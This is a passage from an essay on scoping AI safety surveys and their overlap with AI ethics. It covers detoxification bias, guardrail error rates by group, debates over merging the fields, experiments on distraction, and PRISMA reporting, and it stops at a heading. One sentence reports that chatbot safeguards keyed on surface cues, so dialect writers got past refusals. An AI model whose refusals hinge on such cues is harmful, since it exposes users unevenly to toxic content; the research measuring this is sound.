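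*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) found that making a language model less toxic can also make it worse at predicting text that is written in African American English or mentions minority groups. The paper applied four methods for reducing toxic output to GPT-2, an early language model, and measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. With a method that steers the model's internal activity away from toxicity, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Stronger settings widened the gap. GPT-2's perplexity was originally about three times as high for African American English as for white-aligned English, and the strongest setting of another method raised that ratio to almost 400.

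Xu and colleagues traced the problem to the data from which models learn what toxicity is. Annotators who don't know African American English often mistake it for abuse. Much real abuse also targets minorities, so the words for those groups appear in many toxic comments, and a classifier learns to treat the words themselves as a sign of toxicity.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, found a similar drawback in a larger model at DeepMind. Without a prompt, their model had a 16% chance of producing at least one toxic text in 25 attempts, and filtering its output reduced this to 1%. But detoxified models became worse at handling texts about marginalised groups and texts in their dialects. After strong filtering, people often disagreed with the classifier about the outputs it still scored as toxic. Lowering the score further at that point may do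 little for safety and still make the model worse for those groups.

These models are old, but more recent filters have related problems. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested four filters for training data and three guardrails (models that screen a chatbot's inputs or outputs). Among web sentences that at least one filter had flagged, Meta's Llama-Guard marked 38.1% of those mentioning transgender people as unsafe, compared with 21.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. The other two guardrails showed gaps in the same direction. Human annotators would have kept 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged, but there were only two annotators, and the 500 sentences they reviewed were chosen to include many on which the systems disagreed.

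Their most extreme result calls for more caution. Llama-Guard flagged 95.9% of the sentences mentioning Central Americans, against 26.2% for other regions. But 99.3% of those sentences also contained a term from a list of sexual vocabulary, so the guardrail may have been reacting to the kind of web page the sentences came from.

*Not Safe for All* (2026) compared image-generator prompts in dialect with prompts that contained typing errors of similar size, to separate the effect of dialect from that of unfamiliar spelling. One safety filter flagged prompts in African American Vernacular English at a rate 18.75 percentage points higher than prompts in standard American English. Dialect had a larger effect than typing errors across the filters, but the differences were small and are reported only as a sign of the direction.

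Guardrails can also fail by refusing too little. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) found that chatbots' safeguards responded to surface signals such as a user's stated identity or standard English phrasing. People who wrote in dialect could therefore get past refusals and receive more information, but were also exposed to more toxicity. The study leaves open whether this is fair to them.

A stricter filter can look like progress. Suppose it checks 1,000 posts from each of two groups, and 50 posts in each group are toxic.

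| | Toxic posts caught, each group | Harmless posts blocked, first group | Harmless posts blocked, second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original setting | 40 of 50 | 19 of 950 | 76 of 950 |
| Stricter setting | 45 of 50 | 38 of 950 | 152 of 950 |

The stricter setting catches ten more toxic posts in all, but it also blocks 95 more harmless ones, 76 of them from the second group. A safety paper that reports only the first column would show an improvement from 80% to 90%. If the survey lists that paper under safety and the studies of dialect under ethics, readers will find the method in one chapter and its uneven error rates in another. An entry on toxicity filters should therefore include error rates by group wherever researchers have measured them.

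Some of this conflict is avoidable. Blocking a harmless post is a mistake by the filter's own standard, so better training data could make a filter both safer and fairer, although Xu and colleagues note that better annotation costs more. Sometimes the same change serves both aims. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) examined how refusals vary with the group a request is about. If a model refuses to insult one religion but insults another, refusing both requests would improve safety as well as fairness.

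Conflicts also arise within AI ethics. An auditor needs to know applicants' race to compare a lender's decisions by race, but a lender that collects as little data as possible to protect privacy may never have asked for it. *The Privacy-Bias Tradeoff* (King et al., FAccT 2023) discusses this problem in the US government.

Few of the papers that bring the fields together study such conflicts in general. In the coding of full texts, interactions among safeguards were a central subject in about 4 of the 163 papers. More research exists on particular conflicts, such as the one over toxicity, but survey authors will have to look for it under the names of the individual safeguards.

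### Sorting by venue and laboratory

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh assigned each paper to a field based on its source, which affects most of their results. They also applied the exclusion rules from their earlier review to the safety papers.

Laboratories such as Google Research, Meta and Mila publish a lot of ordinary machine learning, and some of it seems to have passed those rules. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh picked papers at random to illustrate their safety labels. *Consistency Models*, a 2023 OpenAI paper on generating images in fewer steps, appears under malicious deepfakes, and *Adaptive Teachers for Amortized Samplers*, about a general statistical technique, appears under the design of biological and chemical weapons. Someone could misuse either method, but few readers would call the papers safety research. Including more papers like these in the safety collection makes the field look more technical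 and raises the share of disengaged papers.

The ethics collection has the opposite problem, because a safety researcher who presents a paper at AIES is counted as an ethics researcher. AIES has invited work on value alignment since its first meeting, so some of the overlap on learning human values may be safety research presented at an ethics conference. One way to check would be to leave out AIES and see which of the seven topics still appear in the FAccT papers.

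How reviewers sort papers matters even more for fairness. An earlier version of the study reported that the safety literature lacked methods for understanding and reducing bias. But the laboratories on the list do work on bias, as in the paper by Welbl and colleagues. A reviewer could have kept that paper as safety research or excluded it for not focusing on safety. If reviewers usually exclude such papers, their rule will leave bias research out of the safety literature. The study by Xu and colleagues, from two American universities, would probably be in neither collection because it appeared at a conference on language technology.

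ETO sorts articles by content rather than by laboratory, so it doesn't count a paper on image generation as safety research just because of the laboratory's name. However, the result depends on the written definition of safety research.

The list of shared topics depends less on these choices than the list of distinctive ones. Interpretability would stay on the shared list unless well over a hundred papers on one side were shown to be in the wrong field. Removing fairness from the ethics-only list would require reclassifying far fewer papers, perhaps a few dozen on bias from the 35 laboratories.

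## Presenting one field or two: arguments for and against

Interpretability and several other topics belong to both literatures, but a survey author has to decide whether to present one field or two. People who debate this often mix up three proposals. Safety and ethics researchers could merge into one community, with shared conferences, funders and degree courses. They could remain separate but share the name "AI safety". Or one survey could cover both literatures, whatever the researchers call themselves, just as a medical textbook can cover surgery and psychiatry even if surgeons and psychiatrists don't share a conference. Most objections to a single field apply to the merger or the name rather than to a joint survey.

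### Present harms that build up to a catastrophe

In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google to speak about existential risk, told CNN that his concerns "are different" from those of the ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, questions this separation. Most writing on existential risk from AI assumes a decisive event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. Kasirzadeh describes an accumulative path, in which smaller disruptions weaken economic and political systems for years, until a shock that a healthy society could have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse.

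She borrows the mechanism from systems analysis. A disturbance starts in one place, spreads through connections, grows through feedback and pushes the whole system past a threshold. For example, a government expands AI surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions further. Her illustrative scenario, MISTER, is set in 2040 and named after manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In it, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and criminals use networks of hacked household devices to attack power grids.

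The scenario shows that such a path is conceivable, but not that it is likely. Kasirzadeh also notes that not all social risks have existential implications. Discrimination is a separate category in her list of social risks, and no letter in MISTER stands for it. Her argument is therefore a good reason for a survey of catastrophic risk to cover mass surveillance, but a much weaker reason to cover the salary estimates that Keita and colleagues studied.

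Bohdal, Hospedales and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness in AI and Its Long-Term Implications on Society*, try to connect unfair decisions to social collapse directly. A hiring model learns from past decisions and exaggerates the bias in them. Its own decisions then become training data for the next model, which exaggerates the bias again. In their toy model, bias compounds like interest. If β is the factor by which it grows each time, then

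gap after n rounds = original gap × βⁿ

If each round of retraining multiplies bias by a factor β of 1.1, a two-point gap between men and women grows to 5.2 points after ten rounds. If β is 0.9, the gap shrinks to 0.7 points. Bohdal and colleagues expect β to be above 1, because researchers have found models that are more biased than their training data. A group that loses out in hiring, credit and healthcare at once could become poorer and angrier over time. If climate change or another crisis also put the country under strain, the unrest could destabilise it.

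The weak point is the assumption that β stays above 1. In the hiring tests by Gao and colleagues, the bias mostly reversed in later models instead of growing with each generation. This suggests that a bias can change direction within a few years, though it doesn't test the loop directly, because language models don't learn mainly from their predecessors' hiring decisions. The historical cases that Bohdal and colleagues mention also fall far short of extinction. Governments fell or empires withdrew in the French Revolution, the Indian independence movement and the Arab Spring.

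*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) makes the more modest claim that present AI systems could make other existential risks worse. It proposes mechanisms and leaves estimates of their likelihood to later research. This claim is easier to accept, but it gives a survey author little guidance on which present harms matter enough to include.

Ethics researchers have their own reason to be wary of the accumulation argument. A woman whom a model scores lower because of her sex has a legitimate complaint even if society remains stable. A survey that included fairness research only because unfairness might lead to societal collapse would have to leave out most fairness papers, because their subjects have no plausible route to that outcome.

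### Shared methods

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* argues that safety and ethics researchers each have tools the other group needs. Interpretability methods from safety research could make bias audits more thorough. Participatory design, in which the people a system affects help shape it, could help safety researchers decide whose values a system should follow. Roytburg and Miller want more projects that combine methods from both fields. They also want joint conference tracks, doctoral workshops that require technical and social scientists to write papers together, and review panels drawn from both fields.

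Their remaining proposal is a shared benchmark, which might require a model to both resist jailbreaks and treat groups fairly. Combining the results into a single score would be a mistake, since a model that scores 95 for resisting jailbreaks and 55 for fairness has the same average as one that scores 75 on both. Separate pass marks would avoid this. The designers would still have to choose a definition of fairness, and because the common definitions conflict, a model could pass under one and fail under another. Roytburg and Miller might welcome an argument over that choice, as they want a benchmark that forces researchers in both fields to confront their trade-offs.

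A mathematical result from safety research also bears on who takes part in AI development. Valenzuela and Harding (2024) report in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* that Dylan Hadfield-Menell presented it at Stanford in November 2023. He and Simon Zhuang had studied an agent who cares about several things but can tell an optimiser about only some of them. Under mild assumptions, the optimiser keeps taking resources from whatever the agent left out, and the outcome can become arbitrarily bad for the agent. Hadfield-Menell then replaced the agent with many people who each care about something different. By the same proof, the optimiser takes resources from anyone whose interests the designers ignored.

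Suppose a platform has twelve moderators, four for each of three languages, and an algorithm reassigns them to raise a quality score. If the score covers only the first two languages, the algorithm will move everyone to those, and speakers of the third language will lose the four moderators they had. Some of the audience pointed out that this result depends on whether the things people care about are independent. If the moderators for the second language can also read the third, its speakers may do well even though the score doesn't cover their language.

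Ethics researchers have long defended the conclusion of this safety argument, and some developers have acted on a similar idea. At the same workshop, Deep Ganguli of Anthropic described a project in which about 1,000 people, chosen to represent the US population, proposed and voted on rules for a language model. The team trained one model on the public's rules and another on the company's own. The two performed equally well, and the model trained on the public's rules showed slightly less bias on a standard test. Combining the methods did no harm here, but a small difference on one test is weak evidence of a benefit.

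Curtis, Iyer and colleagues (2025) went further and wrote a joint agenda, *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*. It finds a large overlap in what the different groups want from AI and proposes research areas where safety work could take more account of social context. The colleagues include David Krueger, who co-wrote *ARCHES*, and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who has argued for a broad definition of safety.

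This evidence supports collaboration more than it supports a single field, because the fields were separate when researchers did these projects and when the team used interpretability to reduce hiring bias. Separation may still be keeping researchers from using each other's methods, since nobody can count the projects that people in a merged field would have thought of.

### What separate fields preserve

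Keeping the fields separate may also have advantages. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that a scientific community can do better if its members pursue different methods, even when one looks most promising. Suppose 100 hiring models each have a hidden fault. Statistical audits find 60 of the faults and interpretability finds 40. If the two methods succeed independently, they both find about 24 of the same faults, and together they find about 76. If interpretability finds only faults that the audits also find, the total stays at 60.

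Pluralists argue against merging the fields because researchers who shared textbooks, reviewers and benchmarks would all learn to look for the same faults. That could happen, particularly if the better-funded side set the standards. But researchers in separate fields can also fail to correct each other's mistakes. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers worried about existential risk escaped some of academia's burdens, and perhaps lost some of its strengths, by building their own intellectual world. A regulator benefits from two methods only if somebody reports both sets of results, so pluralism is a reason to cover both literatures in one survey.

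### An association for both fields

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) tries to bring AI safety and AI ethics together in one institution. The CDAC Network, a humanitarian organisation that has joined it, traces the association to the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. A steering committee under the computer scientist Stuart Russell began work in May 2024, and the association held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. It now has more than 2,000 members. Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI is an affiliate, and the association's council includes people well known for work on present harms, such as Margaret Mitchell and Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face, and Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute.

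Some of the association's money comes from the safety side, through the Future of Life Institute, which has long focused on existential risk. The institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025) lists a grant of $1.85 million for general support, and its 2026 page of the same title lists another $1.95 million. An ethics researcher could reasonably ask how independent the association can be of such a funder, although nothing in the council's membership suggests that the institute has kept critics out.

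It is too early to tell whether the association brings the fields together or only gives them a shared venue. Roytburg and Miller praised it as an "inaugural act of unification" but noted that its call for papers still put safety and ethics topics in different tracks. The IASEAI conference proceedings from July 2026 list 58 items, on subjects such as privacy in language models and which tasks people would like robots to take over. Once there are a few years of proceedings, a co-authorship study would show whether people from the two fields write papers together.

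### Political weight

A combined field might also have more political influence. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have not mobilised the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to grasp exponential growth. They find that concern rises when messages are about nearer harms, such as lost jobs, unstable relationships and poor mental health. These findings support a wider coalition, but trade unions and mental health charities would fit in it at least as naturally as fairness researchers.

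Governments have tried to build broad coalitions. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, dealt with civil rights and jobs as well as biological weapons. Wang uses such examples to argue that safety is a "boundary object", a loosely shared idea that lets groups work together without agreeing on a definition. On this account, a vague name is useful, and the fields can benefit from it without merging. But anyone can use a vague name, and Wang points out that people talking about an AI cold war have recast export controls on microchips, which are mostly about competition with China, as a safety matter.

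A coalition also acquires the opponents of each of its members. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, March 2024) reported a fear that safety would come to mean what conservatives call "woke AI", and that this would damage uncontroversial work such as preventing bioterrorism. Krueger believes something like this has happened. He says the Trump administration and parts of the technology industry have used the association with "wokeness" to dismiss worries about unemployment, autonomous weapons and extinction, although he isn't sure how well it has worked. The renaming of the British and American institutes in 2025 fits his account but doesn't prove it, since both governments had other reasons to prefer the language of security and standards.

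The best label for a campaigner to use may therefore depend on who is in government. But a survey describes what researchers study, and that description shouldn't have to change after an election.

### Different names for different projects

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about extinction from AI, told Albergotti that there should be different names for preventing AI from killing everyone and getting banks' AI to make fair loans. "AI extinction risk and AI bias risk are different risks," he said. Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, wanted people to name the particular problem they mean, such as deepfakes. Albergotti agreed and compared AI safety to the US agency that protects workers from injury. He argued that nobody would expect that agency to handle discrimination and retraining too, because no single organisation can attend to everything.

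Those who favor presenting two fields warn that a donor who wants to reduce the risk of extinction might give to "AI safety" and end up paying for research on fair lending. A published funding total for the combined field could also make work on preventing extinction look better funded than it is.

Yudkowsky suspects that researchers on bias are widening the term to stop efforts to prevent extinction. But Krueger, who shares the concern about extinction, says people on his own side widened the term first, to make their work look respectable. If he is right, bias researchers were not the first to dilute it, though some may later have had the motive Yudkowsky suspects.

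The two sides also disagree about who used the word first. Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Albergotti that university researchers and companies' trust and safety teams always meant something broad by it, and that Britain's institute had tried to narrow it. Albergotti says that for most of the previous decade a small group used the term for catastrophic risks, while people who studied bias saw themselves as belonging to another field. Both accounts could be true of different groups. Knowing who used the word first wouldn't settle what it should mean now. A narrow meaning also has a drawback, because it implies that discrimination doesn't threaten the safety of the people it affects.

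A more precise name might not stay precise either. According to Krueger, "alignment" once meant stopping a superintelligent system from going rogue. Recently a researcher told Krueger that his own work was alignment but not "that crazy safety stuff", and Krueger thinks the same person might have said the reverse five years earlier.

The dilution argument is a good reason to keep separate totals and headings, but not to keep the subjects in separate books. In the United States, different agencies handle workplace injury and workplace discrimination, and a textbook on employment law can still cover both.

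### Objections from AI ethics

The linguist Emily Bender objects to the word "schism", which Roytburg and Miller use for the gap between the fields, because it implies that safety and ethics were once a single field. She thinks they never were. The history given by Andrus and colleagues supports her, since each field arose in response to a different danger. Calls to "reunite" the fields are therefore misleading, though the two could still merge despite their separate origins.

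In a 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres object to the ideas behind much safety research. They use the acronym TESCREAL for a group of related movements that includes transhumanism, effective altruism (which tries to do the most good with limited resources) and longtermism (which gives great moral weight to the far future). According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, they ask how artificial general intelligence became a dominant goal in AI. They trace the values behind that goal to the twentieth-century eugenics movement. They argue that this goal has led to systems that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while the builders talk about "safety" to avoid being held responsible.

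If Gebru and Torres are right, ethics researchers who joined a merged field would lend their reputation to the people they criticise. But a model could escape human control even if everyone who first worried about this had bad motives. The charge also fits companies that are trying to build general intelligence better than it fits Yudkowsky, who wants them to stop, or the hundreds of researchers who study noisy data and robot control under the name of safety. Gebru and Torres themselves recommend building systems for defined tasks, for which engineers can write safety protocols, and this is close to what a safety engineer would recommend.

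*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, is more descriptive. It explains how the safety community develops and spreads its ideas through online forums, careers advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Valenzuela and Harding report from Ahmed's talk at Stanford that the Alignment Forum works rather like a journal, because it accepts contributions only from people its moderators regard as experts. They also report that forecasts attract researchers, especially when AI progresses faster than the forecasters expected.

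A community as well organised as AI safety might absorb a looser one, and ethics researchers who joined it might have to adopt its vocabulary and priorities. But Ahmed and colleagues chose not to study other communities in depth, so their work doesn't show that safety researchers are more closed than other communities. FAccT also has reviewers who decide which work belongs there. In the discussion after her talk, Ahmed suggested that ethics researchers could learn from how the safety community builds itself up.

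Brian Chen, of the research institute Data & Society, worries about the word "safety". *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (Chen, 2023) draws on the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's history of American civil rights policy. The Truman administration promised Black Americans safety from the "lawless violence" of white mobs. Murakawa argues that this made lawful violence seem legitimate, so reformers improved police procedures and lost the chance to challenge what the police did. Chen expects something similar with AI. People who object to a company's constant monitoring of its workers may be able to demand only an audit, which can check whether the software flags men and women equally often but not whether the company should be monitoring them at all.

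The harm-based definition gives Chen some support, because Harding and Kirk-Giannini leave most research on power and legitimacy outside AI safety. But the word "safety" may not be the reason questions of justice become paperwork, since the same can happen under the word "bias". New York City requires audits of hiring tools under a law about bias, and that law too leaves employers free to use the tools.

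Other critics want to keep the term "safety" but change the work done under it. *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, from the philosopher Seth Lazar's research group, summarises a 2023 article by Lazar and Nelson. They argued against a narrowly technical approach to safety and called for research that treats an AI system as part of the society around it. In the article, they wrote that advanced technologies, if left unchecked, serve power and profit at the expense of human rights and democracy, and that making AI safe includes protecting those values. At the Stanford workshop, Lazar added that setting a goal like safety well requires understanding incentives and power as well as the technology.

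Lazar and Nelson agree with Chen that power matters, but they think the word "safety" can be broadened to cover it. Wang cites an attempt to do this by Vice President Kamala Harris, who asked at the time of the Bletchley summit about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs: "is that not existential for her?" Harris was asking whose safety the summit was about. Survey writers can raise the same question, and it is easier to raise if they describe research on power in the terms that ethics researchers use.

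### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many ethics researchers have a more practical objection, that attention to extinction leaves less for the harms AI already causes. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made this argument in *Scientific American* in 2023. The same year, an editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* disputes, told readers to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, made the most specific version of the claim, that talk of hypothetical existential harms redirects money and lawmakers' attention.

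Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a version of the claim that concerns public opinion. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Each participant saw five headlines and opening passages about existential risk, immediate risks or benefits, except for a control group, which saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

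The headlines about existential risk raised concern about it by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they also distracted people from immediate risks, ratings of those risks should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed.

| Rating of immediate risks | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, scale of 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Not reported | +0.12 |
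| Capability, scale of 1 to 10 | Not reported | Not reported | +0.14 |
| Likelihood, scale of 1 to 10 | Not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact, scale of 1 to 10 | Not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the +0.18 is statistically significant after correction for the large number of tests, and it is a rise, whereas distraction would produce a fall. The one fall, in the second experiment, just misses the usual 0.05 threshold, with a corrected p-value of 0.051. Hoes and Gilardi therefore call the results for impact mixed. The third experiment was larger, and its figures imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of 0.42. Chance alone would rarely produce two results so far apart. The design may have contributed, since people in the second experiment rated one statement of each kind and people in the third rated all of them.

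In the third experiment, participants rated AI as more capable of causing immediate risks than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, whichever headlines they had read. This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make readers forget about bias. It is weaker evidence about the effect of months of news coverage, because participants answered soon after a single exposure.

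Some people have read more into the study. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites it to say that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) rightly counts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question. Buolamwini's claim was about institutions, and a foundation can move its money even if the public's worries don't change.

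The table offers a little evidence about funding. It compares grants made before and after the spring of 2023 to three organisations that work on present harms. Existential risk became a major news story that spring, after the release of GPT-4 and two widely signed public statements.

| Recipient | Funder | Grant in 2021 | Per year | Grant in 2023 | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Justice League | Ford Foundation | $0.57 million over 5 years | $0.11 million | $1.33 million over 3 years | $0.44 million |
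| DAIR | Ford Foundation | $1.00 million over 3 years | $0.33 million | $1.10 million over 2 years | $0.55 million |
| AI for the People | MacArthur Foundation | $0.20 million over 2 years | $0.10 million | $0.35 million over 2 years | $0.18 million |

All three organisations, including the one Buolamwini founded, received more per year after the spring of 2023. In November 2023, ten American foundations also announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. These figures make a sudden collapse in funding implausible. They can't show what the organisations would have received otherwise, and foundations often take months to decide on a grant. Ford and MacArthur are major funders of AI ethics, so they are among the funders least likely to move money to existential risk. A better test would track how a funder or company that supports both kinds of work divided its budget over several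 years.

The evidence is mixed on whether concern about existential risk draws government attention away from other harms. Biden's executive order, issued in the same week as the Bletchley summit, covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. At the summit, three of the four discussions of risk were about subjects connected to existential risk, while democracy, civil rights and fairness shared the fourth. The British organisers said that they didn't mean to play down the other harms and that existing institutions were better placed to deal with them. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report is a clearer case of one subject losing space, because it left out bias to concentrate on emerging risks. But it still covers scams and job losses, so a focus on extinction doesn't fully explain the omission.

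### Both fields in one survey

The two fields compete for pages, as the International AI Safety Report shows. If an author has 200 pages and uses 60 for deception and loss of control, fairness has to share the other 140 with everything else. A joint survey could therefore reproduce the distraction that ethics researchers complain about. An author can limit this by deciding how much space each field gets before starting to write, and by not basing a section's length on how many papers the search found.

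A survey's headings can exclude research in subtler ways. If each chapter describes a risk and then the methods for reducing it, a paper on how to equalise error rates fits easily, but a paper arguing that courts shouldn't use risk scores doesn't. The survey also needs a chapter for research on whether to build or use a system at all. A co-author who works on fairness or AI ethics would probably notice the gap sooner than an author relying on a checklist.

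One workable arrangement is to divide a survey into a part on safety, a part on ethics, and a middle part on shared topics such as interpretability and distribution shift. Each part has its own name and paper count, so a donor interested in extinction risk can still find the relevant total. The arrangement also lets a single survey include researchers who don't want to be associated with each other.

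## Writing and checking a scope statement

After choosing a scope, a survey author has to state it. Since 2009, medical researchers have had a shared checklist for reporting reviews, called PRISMA (Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic reviews and Meta-Analyses). *The PRISMA 2020 statement* (Page, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021) presents the current version, which has 27 items. It is designed mainly for studies of medical treatments, but many of the items suit other subjects. Most surveys of AI safety resemble a scoping review, which maps the research on a broad question. Scoping reviews should follow both the 2020 checklist and a 2018 extension, PRISMA-ScR.

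Both checklists cover what authors should report, but not how to do the review. *Scoping reviews*, a methods paper, recommends using PRISMA-ScR alongside a separate guide to conducting the review. Page and colleagues also warn against using PRISMA to judge a review's quality. An author could report every item and still have chosen a poor scope.

### What authors should disclose under PRISMA

*PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration* (Page, Moher and colleagues, 2021) recommends that authors state their question explicitly, so that readers can check whether the search and inclusion criteria fit it. They should report every search in full, with its date, and how many people screened each paper. Since 2020 they should also cite studies that seem to meet the criteria but didn't qualify, give the reason, and state any "potentially contentious exclusions" clearly. That item concerns individual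 studies, but it makes as much sense for a whole topic, and fairness is probably the most contentious topic an AI safety survey can leave out.

Under the checklist, authors must justify limits on their search, such as by date or language, but need not give a reason for restricting which studies are eligible. An author could therefore declare papers on fairness ineligible without explanation and still comply. Page and colleagues mostly ask authors to report what they did, not what they didn't do, although they accept that a negative statement such as "We did not contact individuals to identify studies" can help. The review of 383 safety papers could have included a similar sentence about fairness terms.

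*PRISMA-S* (Rethlefsen, Kirtley and colleagues, 2021) adds 16 items on searching, intended for every discipline and for scoping reviews too. Authors should paste in each search exactly as they ran it and say so if they used no limits. Even among reviews with a librarian as co-author, only 64% include a search that others can reproduce, according to Rethlefsen and colleagues.

### A procedure for authors

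1. Name the purpose and the readers. A survey for students who want to work on loss of control can leave out hiring bias, but one for officials who regulate hiring tools can't.
2. State a definition that decides cases. "Research on making AI safe" doesn't settle whether a hiring audit belongs. "Research that aims to reduce harm from AI systems, including unfair treatment" does.
3. List the borderline topics, with a ruling and a reason for each. ETO explains some of its rulings with pairs of similar papers. An article arguing that developers should prefer utilitarian ethics is probably out, while one on how to make a system follow utilitarian values is probably in. ETO also has a default, which is to leave a paper out if its relevance is unclear.
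4. Match the search terms to the definition. Every kind of harm in the definition needs terms of its own in the query.
5. Label a sample of papers by hand, to test both the search and the rulings.
6. Report the main results under more than one scope.
7. Point readers to good surveys of whatever is missing. For fairness, one place to start is *A survey on bias and fairness in machine learning* by Mehrabi and colleagues, which Roytburg and Miller consulted when they chose their ethics keywords. It predates ChatGPT, so readers interested in language models will need something newer as well. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh provide a map of both literatures.

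It is best to settle the first four steps before searching and to register the plan publicly, so that readers can see whether a rule that removed fairness papers was in the plan from the start. PROSPERO, the main register, takes only reviews related to health, but anyone can register a review for free on the Open Science Framework.

### Testing the search and the labels

The papers used to test a search should come from different sources than the search terms. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, the 150 relevant test papers came from the same surveys that supplied the keywords. The keywords might have done worse on papers those surveys didn't cite. Page and colleagues give a better example from a medical review. The reviewers built their search from five known studies, then checked that it found those five and three others. Only the other three tested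 the search independently, and three is a very small sample.

A larger set of test papers is more likely to expose a poor search. If a search misses one fairness paper in ten, the chance that it finds all n papers in a test set is 0.9ⁿ. That chance is 35% with 10 papers, so a poor search would often pass, but it falls to 4% with 30.

Authors should also check a random sample of the papers they rejected. Suppose a filter discards 5,000 papers, and 4 of a random 200 are relevant. The filter has probably lost about 100 relevant papers, though the number could easily be anywhere from 30 to 250. This check matters most when software does the screening. Page and colleagues advise using a classifier only on the kind of records it was designed for, and a classifier trained on alignment papers may miss a relevant paper written for FAccT.

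Two people should label the sample separately, and the raw rate of agreement can flatter them. Suppose they label 100 papers, each includes 10, and they agree on 90. By chance alone they would agree on about 82 (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82), so Cohen's kappa is

(0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

which is only moderate. Of the 15 papers that at least one of them included, they agreed on just 5. The other 10 are worth reading together, because each is likely to reveal a borderline topic that still needs a ruling.

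### One literature at three sizes

The counts by Roytburg and Miller illustrate how much a total can depend on scope, although their keyword labels contain errors. Of the 6,442 papers, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords, and 609 matched both. A narrow scope includes only the 2,874 safety-only papers. Adding the mixed papers raises the total by 21%, to 3,483. A broad scope includes all 6,442 papers, 2.24 times the narrow total. Including the ethics-only papers therefore changes the total far more than including the mixed ones.

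The table takes four sentences that a survey might contain about AI safety at these twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025.

| Sentence | Narrow (2,874) | With mixed papers (3,483) | Broad (6,442) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety makes up less than 3% of all papers | True (2.8%) | False (3.4%) | False (6.3%) |
| AI safety papers are outnumbered by ethics-only papers | True | False | False, since it includes them |
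| Most AI safety papers contain an ethics keyword | False (0%) | False (17%) | True (55%) |
| AI safety averages more than 1,000 papers a year | False (about 480) | False (about 580) | True (about 1,070) |

No sentence has the same answer in all three columns. The 0% in the third row was guaranteed because the narrow scope removed every paper with an ethics keyword, so it doesn't measure what safety researchers are interested in.

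A percentage also depends on its denominator. ETO's figure (about 2%) is lower than the one the narrow scope gives here, even though its definition is broad, because ETO counted AI articles from a much wider range of publications.

Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that dividing the fields differently could change their results. Repeating an analysis with different decisions is called a sensitivity analysis, and Page and colleagues want authors to plan such analyses in advance if possible and to report all of them. They suggest that the details may go in an appendix unless the result depends on the decisions. A total that more than doubles does depend on them, so all three totals belong in the main text.

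None of these figures gives the share of fairness research. The 2,959 ethics papers are 46% of the 6,442 total, but the ethics keywords also include "deepfakes", "copyright", "job automation" and "environmental justice". The 2,959 also leaves out some fairness papers, since "fairness" alone isn't on the ethics list. The language model that did the final filtering had instructions to drop dataset papers with no new contribution to ethics or safety, which might have removed some sets of bias tests.

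An author could make a rough estimate using Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who labelled nearly half of their ethics papers as concerning bias in automated decisions. At that rate, about 1,400 of the 2,959 papers would be about fairness, or 22% of the broad total of 6,442. But their ethics papers all came from AIES and FAccT, where fairness is unusually common. Labelling a random 400 of the 6,442 papers for fairness would be better. At two minutes each, that would take one person about 13 hours and give the share to within about four percentage points.

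### Two model scope statements

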